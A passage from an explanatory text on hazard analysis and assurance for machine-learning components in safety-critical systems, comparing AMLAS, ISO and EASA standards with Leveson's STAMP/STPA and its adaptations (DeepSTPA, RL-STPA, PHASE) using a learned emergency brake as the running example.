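These numbers can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 360 false stop signs an hour. The decision software has to filter them out, for example by waiting for several detections in a row. That works well if the errors are scattered at random, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame. Similarly, if testers average the 95% figure over all frames, a detector can pass even though it misses one sign in twenty in every frame.

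The second stage translates the three requirements into terms that suit a neural network. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors combines how many real objects the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The developers must then justify the number by showing that a detector with this score also meets all three original requirements, because better detection can offset worse positioning in a single score.

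The score must also hold across a listed range of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. These make 1,728 combinations. Even 100 test images of each would total 172,800, and a combination such as heavy rain, thick fog and a badly damaged sign would be hard to photograph.

The third stage sets requirements for the data, which must be relevant to the place where the car will drive, complete across the listed conditions, accurately labelled and balanced, with enough examples of rare but dangerous cases. The developers keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for final verification. The last stage is to check whether the component still meets the system's safety requirements after integration.

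AMLAS fills in much of the FMEA row. The function entry is a measurable requirement, the detection entry is a planned test, and the possible causes include shortages in the data. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example and training ends before deployment. Chae and colleagues trained their brake by trial and error, so it falls outside this main scope.

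### Standards for cars

Carmakers work mainly to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The oldest relevant one is ISO 26262, on functional safety. According to UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, it is limited to malfunctioning behaviour and does not cover the intended function itself. It therefore covers a broken radar, but not a radar that works as designed and cannot distinguish a lorry from a bridge.

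ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers this second kind of danger. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. An earlier ISO document (2019) gave emergency braking as a typical application and excluded faults, which ISO 26262 covers.

ISO divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. For the learned brake, an adult crossing in daylight may be a known safe scenario. A pedestrian at night becomes a known unsafe one if tests show that the network often misses people in the dark. Developers can then improve the network or restrict the car to daytime driving. The child on a scooter is an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody tests it or the car meets one. The fourth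 area contains unknown scenarios that the car would handle safely. The aim is to make both unsafe areas acceptably small. Developers can measure progress on known scenarios directly, but they have to infer progress on unknown ones from how rarely further testing and driving produce surprises.

This approach suits learned components well because it covers hazards that arise without any part failing. It also applies to written rules, since the fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds is an insufficiency of specification.

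ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI in production cars. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, so it addresses the concerns of both older standards. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* lists its topics as safety requirements, data quality, protective architecture, verification and the evidence for an assurance argument. The document concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular techniques, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

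All three documents are under revision in 2026. A new edition of ISO 26262 had reached the working-draft stage by March, and a new edition of ISO 21448 by July, but the 2018 and 2022 editions remain current. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

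### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation already has "development assurance", in which engineers pass requirements down from the aircraft to its systems and software and show that each level meets them. EASA proposes to extend it with "learning assurance", which is all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the trained component meets its requirements. The component must also generalise, meaning that it performs well enough on new operational data, and it must be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

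Developers begin by defining a detailed operational design domain for the learned component, which determines what data they need. For a network that detects runways, a domain of "daylight approaches" would be too vague, because the developers also need to know the range of sun angles, runway markings and camera positions. They then have to show that the data are correct and representative. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a research project to find practical ways to demonstrate representative data, generalisation and robustness. The project assessed methods on aviation examples.

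EASA warns in its concept paper that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of the objectives, and it expects limits on how critical a function a machine-learning system may perform. The 2024 edition covers systems that assist people or work with them under full human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

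None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September.

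### Process and behaviour

The main objection to this view is that a well-run data and training process does not show how the component will behave. Even if a team labels its images carefully, balances them across weather and lighting, and documents every decision, its network may still rely on zebra-crossing stripes to detect pedestrians. Qi and colleagues concede that a component may not perform as expected even after a thorough analysis of its development. EASA also acknowledges that requirements passed down through the system may not fully describe learned behaviour. Assurance of conventional software also depends on evidence about process, but reviewers can read the code too.

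Supporters can reply that their methods go beyond process. A requirement such as "Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres" makes a claim about behaviour that a tester could disprove using images the developers never used. An auditor can also check requirements on data, for example by counting whether the data include the required 5,000 images of children on scooters.

This reply is convincing for conditions that somebody has thought to list. The six features in the AMLAS example cover a stop sign half hidden by snow, but not one reflected in a shop window. Fresh test images help only if they happen to include such a reflection. The performance figures are also modest. Passing a test for 95% detection is useful evidence about a detector, but it supports a claim about the car only if other parts compensate for the remaining 5%.

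AMLAS also rests on an explicit assumption that the analysts of the whole system have identified the right safety requirements for the learned component. If they overlooked a hazard, the developers can meet every requirement on data and performance without addressing it. Supporters of STPA argue that analysts are likely to overlook hazards if they look mainly for failures of parts. Some engineers therefore use STPA to supply the requirements and AMLAS to show that the component meets them, or combine the methods in other ways. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes a project that follows AMLAS, uses STPA to find hazards from malfunctions and uses SOTIF to find hazards that arise when the system operates in unsuitable conditions.

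## The second view: treat safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, focuses mainly on how to find the safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given. She proposes looking for ways the whole system could behave unsafely.

### STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety depends on enforcing constraints on a system's behaviour, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from people and objects". An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. The cause can be a broken part, as in older models, but Leveson also includes design flaws, wrong software requirements, confused operators and poor management decisions, and says that most losses involve several of these. She defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints rather than by the probability and severity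 of failures.

In this model, safety is a property of the whole system. Suppose engineers take the 1.5-second braking rule from a car that can slow by 8 m/s every second and install it in a van that can slow by only 6. At 20 m/s, the van starts to brake 30 metres from a stationary lorry, needs 37 metres to stop, and hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. The rule, the sensors and the brakes all meet their specifications, so an engineer who inspected them one at a time would not find the problem.

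Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from the coast of Washington state, where ferries carry cars between islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every car does on a ferry. The device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Although the device and the ferries had both worked as designed, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

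### Control from the brakes up to the regulator

Controllers form a hierarchy in STAMP. In a car, software controls the brakes, the driver supervises the software, the manufacturer decides which software the car has, and a regulator sets rules for the manufacturer. Commands go down the hierarchy and feedback comes up. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson uses "control" broadly to include interlocks and other design features, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts and people's self-interest. A controller's commands are not always obeyed. Pilots, for example, may disregard an instruction from air traffic control if safety requires it, so analysts have to consider what happens if a command has no effect.

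Each controller acts on its process model, and many accidents involving software or human operators begin when that model is wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The control unit may then register the aircraft as stopped and not command braking, although the aircraft is still rolling. Thomas (2024) gives a similar example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrate as they unfold. The computer registers the vibration as a touchdown and disables the thrusters in mid-air.

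Organisations have process models too. For example, a regulator that relies on the dry-road US tests could consider a brake safe even though it performs badly in rain.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and work out how those actions could occur. The automatic emergency brake is a convenient test because analysts can apply the same steps to the learned version and to the 1.5-second rule.

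For the first step, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, provides a list for cars that needs little change. The losses are death or serious injury, and damage to the car or to objects outside it. Two of his hazards matter most for a brake:

- **H-1:** The car does not keep a safe distance from nearby people and objects.
- **H-2:** The car exceeds safe limits for the conditions, for example on speed or braking force.

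Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the car, and this step is the same for both brakes. Vehicles behind the car count as nearby objects, so unnecessary braking can also lead to H-1.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. Written as a table, a simple version looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer | Set standards, order recalls | Test results, crash and defect reports |
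| Developer | Braking software | Release a new version | Test results, recordings from cars in use |
| Driver | Car and braking software | Accelerate, steer, brake, switch automatic braking on or off | View of the road, speedometer, warnings |
| Braking software | Brakes | Apply, release | Camera, radar, wheel speed |

Analysts can often find gaps while drawing the structure. For example, if cars send recordings to the developer only after a crash, the developer never learns about late braking that happened to end harmlessly. The table also shows that the driver and the software control the same brakes, so the designers have to decide what happens if the driver presses the accelerator while the software is braking. Real structures are larger. Thomas's sketch for a self-driving car under test includes safety drivers, trainers, test planners, programme managers, state law and insurance.

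For the rule-based brake, only the details of the developer's row change. The developer produces a new version by editing a threshold instead of choosing data and a reward and retraining a network.

### Four ways a brake command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which each command in the control structure could lead to a hazard. The table shows the results for the braking software's commands when the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and needs 29 metres to stop.

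| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not command braking when a lorry is stationary ahead and the driver is not braking | The car hits the lorry at 20 m/s |
| Given | The software commands full braking when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind | If the driver behind reacts a second later and brakes equally hard, a gap of less than 20 metres is too short |
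| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software commands full braking when the lorry is only 25 metres away | The car hits the lorry at 8 m/s |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software starts braking at 30 metres but releases the brakes after one second of full braking | The car hits the lorry at 12 m/s |

Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete, but this applies only to the types. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, and no proof can assure them that they have considered every relevant one, such as a child on a scooter.

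The context must describe the real situation, not what the controller detects. "The software does not brake when a lorry is ahead" is a correct entry, but "the software does not brake when it fails to detect the lorry" already includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. Analysts can therefore complete the table without knowing how the software works, and the table is almost identical for the two brakes. Chae and colleagues' network can choose weak or medium braking, which the simple rule cannot, so analysts must add one entry for the learned brake: "commands weak braking when only full braking would stop the car in time".

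STPA thus makes analysts write down the situations in which weak braking is wrong, a list that the HAZOP lacked.

The same four types apply to people. A driver might switch automatic braking off after a false alarm and forget to switch it back on. A developer might release a retrained network before repeating earlier tests. Each entry in the table then becomes a constraint on the controller. For the third row, the constraint is that at 20 m/s on a dry road, the software must command full braking by the time the obstacle is 29 metres away.

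### Loss scenarios for the two brakes

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could have no effect. Analysts work around the control loop and look for causes in the feedback, the process model, the control algorithm (the procedure that selects commands), the controller's hardware, and the brakes and road. Each resulting loss scenario leads to at least one requirement:

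| Where the cause lies | Loss scenario | Requirement for the written rule | Requirement for the learned brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Slush covers the radar, and the software does not receive the signal it needs to detect the lorry | Detect the blockage and warn the driver | The same |
| Brakes and road | The software commands full braking at 30 metres, but the road is slippery and the car needs 54 | Estimate grip, and raise the threshold to at least 2.7 seconds on such a road | Include slippery roads in training, and pass tests on them |
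| Process model | The sensors work, but the software misjudges what is ahead | Update the stored distance at once when another vehicle cuts in | Collect and test examples of every listed type of road user |
| Control algorithm | The software judges the scene correctly but still brakes too late | Raise the threshold with speed, to at least 2.08 seconds at 30 m/s | Revise the reward, retrain and test again |

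The analyses are alike in the first row. In the second, the scenario is the same, but the evidence that the requirement has been met differs. An engineer can calculate whether a threshold of 2.7 seconds is enough, but the developers have to test whether the network meets the requirement.

The larger difference is in the last two rows. The rule's process model consists of two stored numbers, the distance to the obstacle and the closing speed, and its control algorithm compares the resulting time to collision with a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An analyst can list how each number could be wrong. For example, the software might still be storing the 60-metre distance to the previous vehicle when another car cuts in at 25 metres. The analyst can also read the threshold and calculate that it is too low at 30 m/s.

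A network that turns camera images into brake commands has no stored number labelled "distance to pedestrian". Suppose it does not brake for a child on a scooter. It may not have represented the child at all, which would be a fault in the process model, or it may have represented the child but still given "no braking" a higher score, which would be a fault in the control algorithm. The remedies differ, since more images of scooters may help in the first case and do little in the second. An analyst who cannot interpret the network cannot tell which fault occurred. Chae and colleagues' simpler network receives the pedestrian's position directly, so an analyst can read part of its process model but not its control algorithm.

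Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario must explain why the process model is wrong, because engineers cannot prevent a problem without knowing its cause. They leave one of their examples unfinished to illustrate this, noting that it still needs a "why". Many scenarios for a learned brake remain unfinished in the same way. The analyst can write "the camera delivers a clear image of the child, and the network does not command braking because", but can only guess at the rest.

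Analysts can make some guesses better than others by examining the reward and the training data, both of which people chose. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The car cannot stop in time, but full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 47 km/h. Under Chae and colleagues' reward, the slower impact lowers the crash penalty by about 1.1 points, but the reward also deducts up to 0.7 points for the lost speed. Braking is therefore better by only about half a point, which is small compared with the 100-point penalty for any crash. If the network's estimates are wrong by one point, it may choose not to brake. Developers cannot tell from the reward whether the trained network behaves this way, but they have a specific reason to test unavoidable collisions and to record impact speeds as well as the number of crashes.

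The analyst can also look for the missing reason one level up, in the control loop between the developer and the software. The analyst can then complete the scenario. The developer released the network because they believed the training images covered all road users, and they had no feedback to correct this belief. This scenario leads to requirements that an auditor can check. The developer must count the training examples of each type of road user, and cars must report late braking even when nobody is hurt. These requirements reduce the chance of a dangerous gap in the training images, but they still do not explain what the network does with an image of a child on a scooter.

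### What STPA offers for learned components

One advantage of STPA is that it doesn't need failure rates, such as the one missing from the learned brake's fault tree. Leveson and Thomas criticise the aviation practice of setting targets such as losing all wheel braking in fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. They consider such targets reasonable for hardware brakes with known failure rates, but say that extensive use of software makes it impossible to ensure the targets are met.

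Analysts can also begin before a design exists, with only one controller, one command and one controlled process. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that 70% to 90% of design decisions related to safety are made at the concept stage. The estimate is old, but early analysis suits learned components well because a team can still decide whether the network should control the brakes directly or only detect obstacles for a written rule. The second option would keep the control algorithm readable, which the analysis above gives the team a reason to prefer.

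The method also covers people and organisations in the same terms as machines. MIT lists a 2023 study of the system through which US laboratories order, process and share diagnostic data. The researchers interviewed fifty stakeholders and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios. They found that oversight was split between agencies and had gaps, which testing any single laboratory's software would be unlikely to reveal.

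In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology extends this argument to AI in general, drawing seven lessons from Leveson's work. He argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system. Several lessons restate STAMP's advice to eliminate hazards instead of only making components reliable, to explain accidents through constraints instead of chains of events, and not to rely mainly on probabilities. Others concern the people who build and run the system, who should share an accurate picture of how it works, carry the safety constraints through from design into operation, and build an organisation that learns from its mistakes.

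The remaining lesson is to curb what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software is so easy to change that developers keep adding to it until nobody understands the result. A learned brake is an extreme case, because developers can retrain it with little effort and no reviewer can read what changed. Dobbe's lessons are useful for deciding who should be responsible for what, but they do not provide a test for a particular network.

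### CAST and Safety-III

The corresponding method for accidents that have already happened is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators reconstruct the control structure and examine why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against hindsight bias, blame and "root cause seduction", the assumption that every accident has one root cause. Investigators who make this assumption usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure, and similar accidents keep happening.

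*Safety-III*, Leveson's January 2026 white paper on healthcare and other complex systems, describes a case in which a hospital nurse did not give a patient a medicine needed before an operation. This type of operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse that it required the medicine. Everyone involved thought that someone else was giving it, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible. The same omission had happened three times before anyone investigated it with these methods.

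An investigator could treat a crash involving a brake controlled by a neural network in the same way. Even if nobody can establish why the network did not respond to the child, the investigator can still establish why the developer considered it ready for release, what the tests covered and what the regulator knew.

Leveson calls her whole approach "Safety-III" in answer to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts Safety-I, in which as few things as possible go wrong, with Safety-II, in which as many as possible go right. Leveson considers both definitions too vague. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota (something going right) while releasing more toxic chemicals. In Safety-III, safety means freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and engineers pursue it by eliminating or controlling hazards. Leveson also separates safety from reliability, because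 a procedure can work the same way every time and still be dangerous when circumstances change.

The white paper's discussion of human intervention is its most useful part for the brake. Drawing on the work of Jens Rasmussen, Leveson sets three conditions for intervention to work. People must be able to notice that something is going wrong, they must have accurate information early enough to act on it, and the design must give them a way to intervene. At 20 m/s, the 1.5-second rule leaves only one metre to spare, so a driver who waits to see whether the network brakes at that point has 0.05 seconds to react. The brake pedal meets the third condition, but the driver's information comes too late to meet the second. A manufacturer can therefore rely on the driver to step in only if a warning comes much earlier.

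### Objections to STPA

Because STPA produces no probabilities, it does little to help a manufacturer decide which of several hundred scenarios to address first. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but this ranks a fatal event that happens weekly the same as one that happens once a century. Leveson replies that the available numbers are unreliable, citing two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which the results of probabilistic risk assessments varied by three to four orders of magnitude. She adds that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing that it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who study accidents rarely see the assessments of systems that had no accidents.

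Her reply also fits learned components less well than other software. Developers can run a network thousands of times and count its errors, as Chae and colleagues did in their simulator. The count is informative, but only for the conditions tested. A project that uses STPA can also measure error rates, and it would be unwise to skip this for a learned brake.

Another worry is that the results depend on the analysts. Two teams may draw different control structures and think of different contexts. Leveson and Thomas reply in part that some mistakes matter little. For example, a team that wrongly labels a command as feedback will usually find the same scenario one step later. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make the results more consistent,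 but it cannot supply knowledge that the team lacks. Leveson's criticism of published comparisons supports the worry, because she says that inexperienced teams often carried out the STPA analysis and did it badly. In her 2026 article, she calls for more research on how well trained analysts perform.

The analysis can also take a lot of work. The small control structure above has about ten commands, which makes 40 combinations of command and type. With two contexts for each combination and five causes for each context, the team would have 400 scenarios to write and review. Supporters say that other methods take even more work. In her slides, Leveson claims that STPA needs "orders of magnitude fewer resources" than traditional techniques, in every comparison that measured this. In her article, she more cautiously describes STPA as less expensive than other standard techniques, particularly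 for experienced users, but says that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. Analysts can limit the work by starting with a coarse control structure and adding detail only where it matters.

The most serious problem for learned components is that stating a constraint does not show that the network obeys it. STPA leads to the requirement that the software command full braking before the obstacle is less than 29 metres away. One multiplication shows that the written rule meets this requirement at 20 m/s if the measured distance and speed are correct, because 1.5 seconds times 20 m/s is 30 metres. The network must meet it for every possible image of every possible obstacle, and no one can test them all. A thorough STPA can therefore produce a long list of sound requirements with little evidence that the network meets the most important ones.

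Supporters can fairly respond that STPA is a method for finding requirements and was never meant to prove that software meets them. Its results can be the starting point for AMLAS, or a reason to place a constraint on a simpler component that engineers can verify. On this defence, STPA is one part of a safety programme, and engineers need other methods for the hardest question about the network, which is whether it meets its requirements. Leveson's slides list extensions of STPA to machine learning under new research.

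## How STPA has been adapted to learned components

Many loss scenarios for the learned brake remained unfinished because an analyst cannot tell from a network's parameters why it did not brake. To find these reasons, some researchers who adapt STPA to machine learning examine the decisions of the people who train the network, others examine its layers, and others run experiments on the finished network.

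### The gap in earlier analyses

In their 2023 survey, Qi and colleagues examined how analysts had used STPA on learning-enabled systems. From 144 papers found by keyword search, they kept the 31 that substantively combined STPA with learning. Eleven of these are about autonomous cars. Others cover ships, drones and factory robots, and one covers the privacy of smart television owners. More than half modify STPA or combine it with another method, such as fault trees. All 31 model the system in operation, but only two also model its development, and none models anything smaller than a whole component.

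Leaving a controller's development out of the control diagram matters little if the controller follows written rules, but a neural network may produce a dangerous output because of training images that someone approved a year earlier, which the diagram doesn't show.

### DeepSTPA: adding the developers

Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which keeps STPA's steps but extends the control structure in two ways. It adds the learned component's data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also represents the network's layers as separate elements.

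They demonstrate the method on Chae and colleagues' braking network. Its developers prepared a simulated environment instead of a data set, so they wrote the reward function and chose the scenarios. They then chose the network's architecture and training settings, including how often it should try new actions instead of repeating ones that had worked. Finally, they planned and ran the tests. If the brake behaves dangerously in use, an analyst can follow the diagram back to these decisions.

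One of the resulting unsafe control actions is supplying an incomplete reward function, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a developer forgetting a secondary goal. Chae and colleagues' reward for the brake, for example, has no term for a car following close behind. An analyst could write that the developer supplies a reward with no term for following vehicles, although the car will drive in traffic. This leads to a requirement that, for every hazard of the whole car, the developers point to a term in the reward or explain why none is needed. An auditor can check this before training begins.

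This is the most useful part of DeepSTPA, but an ordinary STPA with a row for the developer could produce the same entry. Qi and colleagues state that the original STPA cannot identify a developer's mistakes in training unless analysts model the life cycle. That is true of the diagram they use for comparison, which contains only sensors, a controller and actuators. DeepSTPA helps mainly by listing the stages, so that an analyst who knows little about machine learning is reminded to ask about the reward.

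### Can a network layer give a command?

The extension into the network's layers is harder to justify. Qi and colleagues list five unsafe control actions for the brake, and they are of very different kinds:

| Entry | What it describes | Where it fits in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward function | A developer's decision | Unsafe control action by the developer |
| Wrong training settings | A developer's decision | Unsafe control action by the developer |
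| The brake does not give the correct signal | The software's command | Unsafe control action by the software |
| Kernel or stride too large in a convolutional layer | A fixed property of the network | Possible cause of the wrong signal |
| The estimated reward differs from the true maximum | An error in the network's calculation | Possible cause of the wrong signal |

The kernel in the fourth entry is a small window that a convolutional layer moves across an image to pick out features, and the stride is how far it moves each time. Whether the kernel's size can be a control action depends on the definition. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a control action as a constraint that a controller places on the process it controls, as distinct from an input or output that only passes information along. By this definition, a layer that passes numbers to the next layer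 is not a controller. The developer chose the kernel size, so "the developer sets too large a kernel" could count as a control action, but it would then belong with the developer's other decisions and would not need a diagram of the layers.

The distinction matters in practice because analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint. "The kernel must not be too large" is a poor constraint, since no size is too large for every network, and developers could find the limit only by testing the network, which they have to do anyway. The entry also fits the example badly, because Chae and colleagues' network receives positions and speeds, not images.

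The remedies are just as general. For the fifth entry, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a better balance between new and familiar actions, replay of past experience, and extra reward signals. Chae and colleagues had already replayed stored collisions during training. A developer could use the list as a reminder of good practice, but it doesn't identify any situation in which this brake would fail.

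Qi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, based on a table in which they rate the two methods on six attributes. They judge that STPA identifies hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", and they rate STPA low and DeepSTPA high for both cost and difficulty. The table is a fair summary of scope, because an analysis that includes training will produce entries about training. It does not show how many of those entries are real dangers, whether a second team would find them, or whether acting on them would make the brake safer. Qi and colleagues give no counts of hazards or hours of work to support the ratings, and the STPA results come from an earlier study of a minimal braking system. The higher cost rating is the most believable, since it counts against their own method.

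### RL-STPA: phases, disturbances and retraining

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, make no attempt to draw a control structure inside the network. Their method is for systems that learn by trial and error, and it divides the mission by time instead:

1. Analysts define losses, hazards and constraints as in ordinary STPA.
2. They split the mission into phases, using the order of events, expert knowledge and groups of situations in which the network's internal activity is similar.
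3. Developers train the network on the whole mission with a single reward, then test it on each phase separately.
4. Analysts apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to each phase.
5. Testers disturb the system to find out when unsafe actions occur. They can add noise to the sensors, block up to half the field of view, delay signals, slow the motors' response, or add wind and fog.
6. Analysts turn the results into limits on where the system may operate and changes to its training.
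7. Developers retrain the network and return to the second step, until it meets the safety criteria.

Training on the whole mission lets the network learn manoeuvres that serve several goals at once, while separate tests show how it handles each phase. Testers can also score a phase with its own formula. For obstacle avoidance, Senczyszyn and colleagues use a penalty of −5 × (*m* − *d*)/*m*, where *m* is the minimum permitted distance from an obstacle and *d* is the distance that the drone's lidar measures. If the minimum is 0.25 metres, a drone 10 centimetres from a tree scores −3, and one that touches it scores −5. Testing phases separately can miss problems that arise in the transition from one to the next. For example, a drone that reaches a tree at the end of a fast flight may be harder to steer than one that starts a test from a fixed distance.

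The fourth and fifth steps differ from STPA more than their names suggest. In the fourth, analysts treat "obstacle avoidance" as one control action, although a flight controller has to issue many small commands to get around a tree. This keeps the table of unsafe actions short and readable, but analysts cannot use it to identify which command was wrong. In the fifth, testers record the conditions in which the controller fails, rather than reasoning about how the feedback or the process model could mislead it. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals correlations and gives little understanding of the network's decisions. For a brake, such tests could show that failures become common when the camera image arrives three frames late, which is useful even if nobody knows why.

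### The drone experiment

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within half a metre of the target. They trained it for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into flight to the area, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a point on the other side. They ran each condition 20 times:

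| Wind | Success rate | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 11 |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 8 |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. Their own analysis contradicts this. In the first step, they defined coming too close to an obstacle as a hazard and required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres away. With a single tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs and hit nothing, but it still broke that limit, so it entered a hazardous state in the easiest condition they tested.

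The limit of 4.5 m/s is hard to defend even if success is the only criterion. The drone failed once in 20 runs at that wind speed. If it had the same independent chance of failing at every tree, it would get past ten trees in a row on only about 60% of its trips. Even the perfect scores in lighter wind don't rule out a failure rate of several per cent, because 20 runs are too few. The success rate drops by 40 percentage points between 4.5 and 9 m/s, but the table has no results between those speeds, so the effect of a gust slightly above the limit is unknown. The results also may not hold in most forests, where trees vary in size.

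The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that this network copes badly with strong wind and may struggle with clusters of trees. An ordinary test at several wind speeds would have exposed the problem with wind. STPA added the separation limit, which revealed dangerous flying that the success rate did not show. The conclusion about safe deployment leaves out this finding.

The team responded in the next round of training by adding a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, along with further stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level. They did not report how the retrained drone performed, citing a lack of space. The paper therefore contains no evidence that feeding hazards back into training removes them, or that the retrained network is free of new ones.

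### PHASE: data, development and use

PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline by Rismani and colleagues, changes STPA less than either of these methods does. It keeps the four steps but applies them separately to each part of the process, such as collecting data, developing the model and using the finished system. Each part has its own hazards and control structure. The guideline also covers more kinds of loss, such as loss of privacy or fair treatment.

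Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to draw boundaries around things that people can control. They see limits to drawing a boundary around the model itself, because developers control its data and architecture but not what it learns. DeepSTPA takes the opposite approach and diagrams the layers inside the model.

They tested the approach on three systems and drew three control structures for each. One system is a linear model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. It is meant to warn doctors before they suspect the infection themselves. One hazard at the data stage is that the training data contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test only for babies who already look ill, the model could learn to associate the test with sepsis and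 score well on past records without ever warning doctors before they suspect sepsis. The unsafe control action is the data team's choice of variables, and one possible cause is that the team did not consult physicians.

In this example, an analyst using STPA can find the problem before anyone has trained a model, by asking what the system is for and who chooses its inputs. Other checks could miss the problem because the database works, the labels may all be right, and the accuracy score would not reveal it.

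The analysis of the model in clinical use depends on hospital policy, so it can change even if the model's parameters stay the same. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top of the control structure and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use the system, the software constrains what they do, and the alarm becomes a control action. The analyst then has to consider what happens when the alarm is missing, wrong, late or too frequent. Too many false alarms could lead doctors to ignore a real one.

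The second system, an artificial pancreas, is closer to the learned brake. It measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin. Researchers in Canada are developing a version in which a program trained by trial and error sets the dose, and no person approves each injection. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the device in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions, such as setting too large a dose or delivering it at the wrong time. They also found seven loss scenarios, but two of these were simply that the developers had designed the algorithm or its reward badly, which is little better than the "insufficient training" an analyst might enter in an FMEA table.

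Analysing development separately produced more specific scenarios. In this analysis the developer is the controller, and the control actions are designing the reward, building the simulated patients and selecting the inputs. The reward might favour quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health, or the simulated patients might leave out groups that are also missing from clinical trials. A doctor can check for both problems before the device treats anyone.

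The number of unsafe control actions does not reliably measure how thorough the analysis was. Rismani and colleagues treat the glucose monitor's readings as a control action, although the readings are feedback by their own definition. An analyst who treated them as feedback might therefore count fewer than 17 unsafe control actions without missing any danger.

The third system is an image generator that artists use for storyboards. It is not safety-critical, but earlier work on it gives a rare estimate of how long such analysis takes. For *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such generators. They then applied both FMEA and STPA to three stages of the process. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage, and did not carry out either method in full.

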